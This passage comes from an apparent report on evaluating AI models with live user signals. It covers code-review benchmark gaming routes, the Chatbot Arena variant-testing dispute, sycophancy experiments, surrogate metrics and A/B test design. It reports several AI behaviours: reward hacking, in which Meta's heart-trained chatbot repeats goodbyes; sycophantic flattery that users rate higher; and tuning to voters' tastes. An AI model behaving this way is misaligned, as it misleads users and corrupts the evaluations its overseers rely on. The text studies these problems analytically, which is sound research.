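Zhang and colleagues tested this proxy score in several ways. Experts repeated the matching step for 125 suggestions and agreed with GPT-5 Nano on 85.6% of them. Other experts rated 150 comments without seeing the programmers' reactions, and across 11 tools their ratings correlated with precision at 0.69. The team also ran the tools on a fixed set of 50 pull requests with 136 known issues. The precision ranking on this set had a correlation of 0.69 with the original precision ranking, though with so few tools the 95% interval runs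 from 0.12 to 0.94. For F1 the correlation was −0.05, so the fixed set does not support the default ranking. Zhang and colleagues had expected this, because programmers fix what matters to them while experts list everything they find.

The fixed set was more useful for confirming changes over time. The daily scores shifted suddenly eight times across six tools, and five of these shifts matched product updates the vendors had announced. The team had run the fixed set before and after five of the eight shifts, and each time its score moved in the same direction as the daily score. Daily scores can therefore show when a tool has changed, and rerunning the fixed set can confirm it.

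Zhang and colleagues also list five ways in which a vendor could game the benchmark:

| Route | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Install the bot mainly in projects where programmers accept nearly everything | A limit of 50 pull requests per author, project and bot; optional filters for team projects |
| Word suggestions so that the judge model matches them easily to later fixes | Checks by experts and other judge models; a stricter method that looks for evidence that the comment caused the fix |
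| Flood reviews with trivial suggestions | Ignored suggestions lower precision; the judge's instructions exclude most formatting changes |
| Create projects that ignore a competitor's suggestions | The same limit; scores pooled over many independent projects |
| Improve the bot only while someone is measuring it | Continuous measurement; detection of sudden shifts |

These defences make fraud difficult, since a vendor would have to change how thousands of programmers behave. They are less effective against a bot that learns, without any fraud, to raise only small, easy problems. A programmer can fix a missing check in a minute but may leave a serious design flaw for a later pull request, and the benchmark then counts the warning about the flaw as a mistake. The vendors also have an interest in the result. Most of the team works at Martian, which runs the benchmark, and one member each comes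 from Greptile and Augment, whose tools it evaluates. Greptile ranked second on precision. Developers can also train a review model on the accept-or-ignore labels, as the team did in a small experiment, which makes the benchmark part of a feedback loop.

### How public votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, has let the public score models since 2023. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) credits this design with varied prompts and unbiased comparisons, but warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

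Counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength π such that

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B in 75% of votes, A is three times as strong as B. If B beats C in 60%, B is 1.5 times as strong as C. A is then 4.5 times as strong as C, and the model predicts that A would win 4.5/5.5, or 82%, of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena publishes the strengths as ratings on a logarithmic scale. On the usual version, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and 100 points means winning 64% of votes.

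Opponents play the same role here as shared items do in a written test. Two models that never met can be compared if a chain of common opponents connects them and voters ask for the same kinds of work throughout. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found problems with both conditions. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating still reflects the questions voters asked while it was active. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the final order of the others.

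### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, combines records of two million votes from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals'. The paper's best-known finding is that a company could privately test several unnamed variants, see each one's score, release the variant it preferred, and leave the other scores unpublished. Meta had 27 such variants on the site in March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google had ten between January and March, and the team found none from academic labs. The peer-reviewed version, for the NeurIPS conference, keeps the figure of 27 but attributes it to "one provider".

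They also found that companies had very unequal access to data. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt visitors send to it, so it collects more prompts when it enters more variants or its models appear more often. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) shared 29.7%. These prompts help a company prepare for future ones because some are repeated. In a sample of nearly 200,000, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

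By then the release of Llama 4 had caused a scandal. Llama 4 Maverick entered the rankings in second place in April 2025, but testers found it much weaker elsewhere. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, which showed that the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, Maverick dropped to fifth.

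People had voted on a different model from the one Meta released to the public. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Willison had noted at the launch that Meta's announcement credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". The standard version later came 32nd. The Decoder cautions against reading too much into that position, because many models had almost the same score and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

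Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the uneven quality on early technical problems. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Both accounts could be true, because Arena has no fixed questions to memorise and a company can tune a model for it without training on a test set.

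### The best of 27

Private testing can raise a published score even if nobody customises anything. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, and the company publishes the highest. If Φ(z) is the probability that one error is less than z standard errors, the probability that all 27 are is

Φ(z)²⁷.

At z = 1.95 this is about one half, so the luckiest variant's score has an even chance of being at least 1.95 standard errors too high. On average it is 2.0 standard errors too high.

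With 1,000 votes against well-matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The published score would then overstate the model by about 22 points. A 22-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, but it can change a model's rank because the leaderboard is crowded. When Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, it scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries.

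LMArena replied in a statement on Arena's website that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals and so differed only by chance. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks its highest score benefits from chance.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculated gain for equally good variants is about 14 points, close to LMArena's figure. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much voters like the variants.

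Real variants do differ. Two release candidates of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. If the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measurement has a standard error of 11, the highest score will be about 46 points above the variants' average. Roughly 35 of those points are a real advantage with voters and 11 are luck. New votes after release would remove only the 11 points that came from luck.

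### What LMArena disputed and what it changed

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit several, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test several variants, so smaller developers may well not have known they could.

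It also objected to a claim that open models accounted for only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues' similar figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%.

LMArena stressed that it published scores only for models that companies released. Willison thought this missed the point, since a company could still submit dozens of variants and release whichever scored highest.

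Arena's 30 April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), addresses part of the problem. If a model's votes were collected before its release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. When a model gets a score shortly before its public release, the company must confirm in writing that the scored and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

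Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to go further by publishing every private score and capping the number of variants, suggesting three at a time. The new policy still lets a company test several variants, shares the results only with that company, and lets it withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Arena also continues to show leading models more often, and says it reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the ratings. However, reweighting can't show how a retired model would do on current questions. Companies with unreleased models on the site still receive conversation data to help improve those models.

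### Tuning to the voters' taste

New votes correct for luck, but they come from people with much the same preferences as before. In a response quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if its data and pre-release tests help companies cater to those preferences. In another passage, reported by The Logic, it said that such testing shows companies "which variant our community likes best". The votes do measure that, but how useful they are to a buyer depends on how closely the buyer resembles the community. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst has said that the test doesn't show whether a model suits businesses, which are Cohere's customers.

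Singh and colleagues trained a small model three times to see how much Arena data could help. The runs were the same length, but Arena data made up none, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. As the proportion of Arena data increased, the share of comparisons that their model won rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Arena data did not improve the model's scores on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

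LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a static benchmark with a language model as its judge, so the experiment provides little evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but the correlation may be weaker for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how many rating points a company could gain. Maverick is better evidence that tuning can win over human voters, since its customised version did so on prompts that people were typing in for the first time.

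Renewing a test solves the problem of memorisation, provided the items are really new. It can't stop developers from learning what the judges like, because the judges' taste changes much more slowly than the questions do. Benchmarks with checkable answers, such as programming contest problems labelled by date, are less exposed to this because a program either passes the test cases or fails them. When the score comes from voters or from programmers accepting suggestions, models will still be rewarded for pleasing them, even if the data is new every day.

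## Choosing a live signal and testing what it stands for

Anyone who builds a feedback loop first has to choose what to count. The fastest signals mostly show how users felt about an answer. Signals closer to the intended outcome often take weeks or months to arrive, and many things besides the model affect them.

| Signal | Examples | Known biases |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings | Thumbs-up, stars, emoji | Few users rate; people reward answers that please them |
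| Behaviour | Edits kept, complaints, repeat questions | The same action can mean success or failure; logging faults |
| Outcomes | Task finished, code still in use months later | Slow; depend on other people's work too |
| Return visits | Sessions per user, days active, renewals | Slow and noisy; dependence brings people back as well as satisfaction |
| Grades from another model | A model marks faults in a sample of conversations | The grader's own errors and tastes; it sees only the transcript |

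### What ratings reward

Ratings are cheap to collect and work for any task, and some companies train on them directly, as Meta did with the heart reaction. Their main weakness is that people tend to give higher ratings to answers that tell them they are right.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. People who got the sycophantic version felt 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right in the three experiments, and were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the AI's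 answers higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) put the gain in rated quality at 9%.

These are intentions after a single session, and nobody followed up to see who apologised. The third experiment also had no outside verdict on who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. The imagined disputes did have one, but participants had nothing at stake in them.

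Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement, told two others to be agreeable to different degrees, and left the fourth unmodified. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer on 81.9% of questions, the unmodified version on 59.6% and the most agreeable version on 8.7%. Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one version. Their average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the unmodified one. The two agreeable versions satisfied people no more than the unmodified version, which was already fairly sycophantic.

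A company that chose between these versions by rating would have rejected the accurate one. But users may have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement, and the accuracy scores came from different tasks than the ratings. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. The study shows that approval can fall sharply without any measurable loss in the quality of the work, though not that the accurate version was more useful to writers. The risk extends beyond experiments. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update because it flattered users.

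### What behaviour can mean

Behavioural data covers every user, including the many who never rate anything, but it needs interpreting. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because these looked more relevant beside the bad results. Bing's executives had made share of searches and revenue per search their main long-term goals, and by those measures the bug looked like a large improvement.

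Kohavi and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session.

Total searches depend on the number of users, sessions per user and searches per session. In an A/B test, the design fixes the number of users. Searches per session are hard to interpret, because struggling users may search more or may give up and search less. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if people are satisfied and come back. Suppose someone has ten sessions a month with two searches each, or 20 searches. A bug that raises searches per session to 2.3 brings the total to 23, an apparent gain of 15%. If the frustrated user later drops to eight sessions a month, the total falls to about 18, but a short test would show only the initial gain.

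Amazon had a similar experience. Linden (2012), a former employee, recalls that pop-up advertisements won A/B tests and stayed up for months, until staff could show that they were hurting customer happiness and revenue in the long run. Message counts for chatbots are also ambiguous, because a user who sends five more messages may be absorbed in a subject or may be rephrasing a question that the model keeps misunderstanding.

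A metric can sometimes change when users' behaviour hasn't. One Bing experiment added code that slightly slowed the page after a click, and clicks seemed to increase. Some browsers, particularly Safari, often drop the message that records a click when the user leaves the page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. Kohavi and colleagues recommend continually running A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 of these tests should show a significant difference. If many more do, something is wrong with the measurement.

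### How much activity reaches an outcome

For a coding assistant, a developer could count lines written, changes saved, projects or finished releases. The choice makes a large difference. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub and found that AI tools raised commits (bundles of saved changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

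The gap between commits and releases is a little smaller than it looks, because the 180% rise in commits includes agents that work on their own. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140%. Agents that edit code alongside the programmer had the most lopsided effect, raising lines of code by 741% but releases by 20%.

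Demirer and colleagues say the gap arises because people still have to review, test and release what the AI writes. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them, and the data aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

The study was not randomised, so the researchers matched each programmer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and checked that the two groups' activity had followed similar trends beforehand. Programmers may still adopt AI just as they start a busy project, but that would probably inflate all the figures and wouldn't easily explain why the effect shrinks steadily from code to releases.

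A model trained to increase commits could therefore succeed without getting much more software to users. Counting releases measures delivery more directly, but a much better model might barely raise the count if reviewers are already overloaded. Developers can at least see where the gains stop by recording several stages from commit to release.

### Grades from another model

Developers can also have a model read a sample of conversations and mark specific faults. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used this method on 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, during one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded irrelevant conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest for signs that the assistant was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. The study found severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations.

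Such grades can catch harm that users wouldn't report. In most of the cases where people had apparently taken up a false belief, they went on believing it and expressed no regret, so a thumbs-down button would be little use. But the grader misses what happens outside the chat, and people who act on bad advice may never come back to report it.

More than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's grade. That standard is lenient. The scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a grader that always gave "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe". When a fault is this rare, even a few false alarms per ten thousand conversations can distort the measured rate. Teams that rely on a model's grades should have people recheck the severe cases and a random sample of the others.

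### When a quick signal can replace a slow outcome

A developer who ships a new version every few weeks can't wait a year to learn whether the last one helped. Statisticians call a quick measure that replaces a slow one a surrogate. In 1989 Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Among users with the same signal, knowing which version they used must tell you nothing more about their outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states this formally, roughly as

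version ⟂ outcome | signal, user characteristics,

where ⟂ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

A single signal rarely meets this condition, so Athey and colleagues combine many of them into a surrogate index. They use past data to build a formula that predicts the slow outcome from the quick signals, then apply it to both groups in a new experiment. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-run effect. The method requires that the comparison between the groups is fair, that the signals together meet Prentice's condition, and that the relationship between signals and outcome is the same in the new experiment as in the past data.

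Suppose that an assistant answers tax questions and that everybody rates every answer. The thumbs-up arrive immediately, but the tax office finds the mistakes a year later. The company then launches a more agreeable version:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a thumbs-up | 50% | 60% |
| Right, among those with a thumbs-up | 90% | 75% |
| Right, among those with a thumbs-down | 60% | 50% |
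| Right overall | 75% | 65% |

The index, based on the old version's records, predicts that 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 60% = 78% of the new answers will be right, a gain of three points. Accuracy actually falls by ten points. Prentice's condition fails because the new version also earns approval for agreeable wrong answers, so a thumbs-up no longer means what it did for the old version.

### How a signal can rise while the outcome falls

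The tax example shows the surrogate paradox. The new version improves the signal, and a better signal goes with a better outcome under both versions, yet the outcome gets worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that even a strong correlation doesn't rule out the paradox. Proof that raising the signal improves the outcome on average doesn't rule it out either, because the new version may raise the signal in some other way, or for the wrong people.

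Past data can also overstate how much raising a short-term signal will improve a long-term outcome. People with a lot of free time use a product more this week and are more likely to still be using it next year. Free time explains both, but a formula built on their records will attribute their retention to this week's use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a company that increases use with constant notifications may raise short-term engagement but reduce long-term retention.

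*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox:

- Under each version, users with a higher signal tend to have better outcomes.
- The new version shifts the signal upwards, or at least not downwards.
- Among users with the same signal, outcomes are no worse under the new version than under the old one.

The tax assistant meets all of these except the last. To check that one directly, a company has to measure the slow outcome under the new version, which it had hoped to avoid.

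### How often this happens in practice

Reversals seem to be rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom did not consider reversals a common problem. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early effect on the same metric the company wants to improve in the long run.

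The exceptions are mostly changes to pricing, aggressive attempts to make money from gamers, and changes to the quality of content. Facebook, for instance, removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos and lost 0.5% of watch time in three weeks, but by three months watch time had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's.

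The exceptions matter more for AI models than their rarity suggests, because training on users' reactions changes the quality and appeal of every answer. The reassuring evidence also comes mainly from search engines, video services and social networks, and it concerns outcomes that companies want, such as activity and renewals. A chatbot that made people dependent on it could do well on both the early metric and the later outcome. Companies also stop obviously bad experiments early, so they have few long records of harmful changes.

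Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments. With enough of these, a team can check whether the versions that improved the early signal also improved the later outcome. However, if chance puts keener users in the group with the new version, both numbers rise, so the two will seem related even when no version had any effect. One solution is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other.

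A signal that passes is still subject to Goodhart's law. One participant gave the example of a company that learns that people active on day seven tend to be active on day 60. The company could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-seven activity and break its link to day-60 activity. Surrogates also transfer badly between kinds of change, so one that works for notifications may mislead a team that is changing a ranking or a model.

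### How many users a test needs

Even a well-chosen signal is useless if the test is too small. A common rule for the size of each group in an A/B test is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the current rate and d is the smallest change the team wants to detect. The 16 is a rounded version of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no change.

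Suppose that 3% of answers get a thumbs-up and the team wants to detect a relative improvement of 2%, from 3% to 3.06%. Then d is 0.0006, and

n = 16 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.0006² ≈ 1.3 million.

Each version therefore has to give about 1.3 million answers, of which roughly 39,000 will get a thumbs-up. Detecting a 1% improvement would take four times as many answers. The formula also assumes that answers are independent. If some users approve of everything and others never press the button, the team needs more answers.

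Tests for rare harms must be even larger. At the rate of 0.076% that *Who's in Charge?* found, detecting a 10% relative increase would take about 2.1 million graded conversations per group. A small test that finds no increase in severe cases is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Running a test for longer doesn't always make the result more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that for sessions per user, the confidence interval hardly narrowed over a month, because differences between users grew as fast as the data accumulated. For this kind of metric, a team needs more users from the start. Early results are also erratic. If a new version has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of results after three weeks. A team that checks daily and stops as soon as the number looks good will often ship a version that has no effect.

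### Harm that an average hides

A test can be large enough and still miss serious harm, because it compares averages. If a new version gives 98% of users a benefit of one unit and costs the other 2% 20 units each, the average change is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.58.

The average would stay positive until each of the harmed users lost 49 units. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings make this worse because they don't record how much a user gained or lost, so someone who lost their savings on bad advice counts the same as someone who disliked a joke.

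An A/B test can't identify the harmed users individually, since each person sees only one version, and the signal may not identify them either. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that a change can harm some people even if it lowers no one's signal and a higher signal harms no one. For example, a companion chatbot might please a lonely user as much as anyone else while discouraging them from seeing friends.

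A team can compare the groups it has reason to worry about. In the Claude.ai data, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so a company-wide average would largely reflect programmers. Jabbour and colleagues also want evaluators to allow for differences between parts of the population.

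Smaller groups give less precise results. In the test with 1.3 million answers per version, a group that receives 2% of the answers gets 26,000. That is enough to detect a relative change of about 14% in the thumbs-up rate, but not one of 2%. Checking many groups also produces false alarms, about one for every 20 groups at the usual threshold. It helps to name the most vulnerable groups before the test and give them larger samples, and to have people read the worst conversations, whatever the average result.

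### Novelty and long-running control groups

Users often react to a change because it is new. They may click on an unfamiliar button out of curiosity, or work more slowly until they get used to a new layout. When Pinterest introduced notification badges, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. Time spent on Facebook initially fell when the site began sending people only the most relevant notifications, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.

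Teams can look for novelty effects by analysing only new users, who have no old version to compare with, or by leaving out the first week. Kohavi and colleagues caution that most trends people notice in the first days are just noise settling down. Real effects can take much longer than a typical test to develop fully. Participants in the workshop said the effect of social media ranking changes on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size.

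To measure slow effects, a company can keep a random group of users on the old version for months or years. This is the most direct check on a surrogate, but engineers have to maintain the old version, and the control group misses any real improvement. The company also needs to assign users afresh for each experiment. Three months after one Bing bug, the affected users had not fully returned to their earlier behaviour, so any new test that reused the same groups would have started with a difference between them.

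Feedback loops make control groups harder to interpret. If the model changes every week, a six-month comparison measures the combined effect of about 26 updates. It may show that users are worse off but not which update was responsible, so the company may also need shorter tests of individual updates. The control model must stay frozen. If it keeps learning from conversations with the new model's users, it will learn the same behaviour, and the comparison will understate the loop's effect.

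## Training a model on live feedback

Meta and Cursor have both published accounts of training models on their users' reactions. In each case the chosen metric improved, but the model also learned behaviour its developers didn't want. Meta ran a controlled experiment on a chatbot and published most of the figures. Cursor, which retrains a coding model several times a day, has disclosed less.

### Why Meta chose the heart

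People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts as a training signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Developers usually train chatbots on the preferences of paid annotators who follow written guidelines, but the Meta team argued that annotators' priorities can differ from users'. They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, but Meta has enough traffic to collect hundreds of thousands of them.

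To test the link with satisfaction, the team compared what new users did on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts they had sent. Users whose share of hearted messages was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-ups and 7% lower for the same difference in thumbs-downs.

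This is weak evidence for making hearts a target. People who enjoy chatbots may give hearts and come back regardless of the answers they get. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average heart rate. Even if hearts caused people to stay, raising the rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, the best result in the experiment, would improve the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The team reports no retention figures for the models it trained.

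### How well the reward model predicted hearts

The team trained a reward model on a million messages. They raised the share with hearts to 10%, far above that in ordinary traffic, to give the model enough examples to learn from. The model took up to ten turns of a conversation as input and estimated the probability that the latest answer would get a heart. On 5,000 later conversations, it scored a message with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering such cases out of the data made little difference, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

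Next they tested whether the reward model could predict A/B test results. Ten versions of the chat model answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the team compared each version's average score with the change in its live heart rate. The correlation was 0.95. With ten versions, the 95% interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta could use the score, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less.

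However, nobody had trained any of the ten versions to raise this score. Goodhart's law applies to reward models too, so the 0.95 doesn't show that the score stays accurate once models are trained to raise it.

The two models that Meta then trained on hearts give a little evidence on this. Their average scores rose by 18% and 33%, while their live heart rates rose by 10% and 28%. Both forecasts were too high but within the published margins of error, so the reward model may well have kept predicting hearts. The bigger problem was that a higher heart rate no longer indicated better answers.

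### What training on hearts changed

The team started from a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model generated four answers, a reward model picked the best, and training made that answer more probable, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The team used separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own prompts. They fixed the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and varied only the weight for hearts.

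| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. The scores, like Arena's ratings, come from a Bradley-Terry model, so the gaps between them are more informative. A gap of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. The loss is modest for a typical answer, although an average can hide a few answers that are much worse. These figures are also a reward model's estimates, and the team reports no human comparison.

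The most visible change was in tone. The trained models were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

### How solid the gains are

Meta assigned users at random to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. With a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts would produce about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,100 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The published 95% intervals for the gain are 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one.

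Those intervals are probably too narrow. Meta randomised users but analysed every prompt as an independent trial. If each user sends m prompts, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between one user's reactions to different messages. With 20 prompts per user, a ρ of just 0.01 would leave the moderate gain short of significance at the usual 5% level. The aggressive gain would survive unless ρ exceeded about 0.4. So the 28% is fairly secure and the 9.7% is not, which is awkward because the team considered the moderate version the better compromise.

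Meta also counted hearts per message, so the rate could rise without users giving more hearts if conversations became shorter. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to close conversations. If a group of users gave one heart in 900 messages instead of 1,000, the rate would rise by 11%, more than the moderate version's entire gain. Hearts per user would show whether this happened, but the team doesn't report them.

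*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that this is a general weakness of A/B tests on chatbots. Each version answers prompts from its own users, and those prompts depend on its earlier answers. In a hypothetical example, two models draft emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the better one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the other on 30%. The better model's drafts impress its users more, so they give it harder work. After two rounds, the better model's success rate is 81% and the weaker model's is 87%, so a company that followed the live metric would release the weaker model.

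The effect can also raise a model's success rate if the model steers users towards easy requests, for instance by ending each answer with an offer to do something simple. Li recommends reporting success separately for each important kind of prompt. Developers can also remove the effect by replaying the same prompts to both models.

### Goodbyes that earn hearts

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned this pattern, and training then made farewells more common. The model replied to one greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The aggressive version answered a string of gibberish messages with one goodbye after another.

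The word "bye" accounts for little of the gain. If messages with "bye" get twice as many hearts, adding it to another 2.1% of messages raises the total by about 2%, but the aggressive version gained 28%. Most of the rest probably came from the cheerful tone, which is harder to classify as a hack because some users may really prefer it.

Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. The moderate version didn't repeat its goodbyes, but it had already nearly tripled its use of "bye". Its increase in farewells was about three-fifths of the aggressive version's, while its increase in hearts was only a third, so the unwanted behaviour grew before most of the benefit arrived. A simple word count would catch this growth, which a team looking only for bizarre transcripts would miss. The Meta team suggests that future training reward hearts only when helpfulness is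 high.

### Cursor's loop for code suggestions

Cursor built its first such loop for Tab, a feature of its code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor quickly learns which suggestions people accept.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

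0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if users of the old model accepted 30 suggestions out of 100, users of the new one would accept about 30 out of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. This helps users, because wrong suggestions are distracting, but the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which the acceptance rate alone doesn't show.

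### Composer's five-hour cycle

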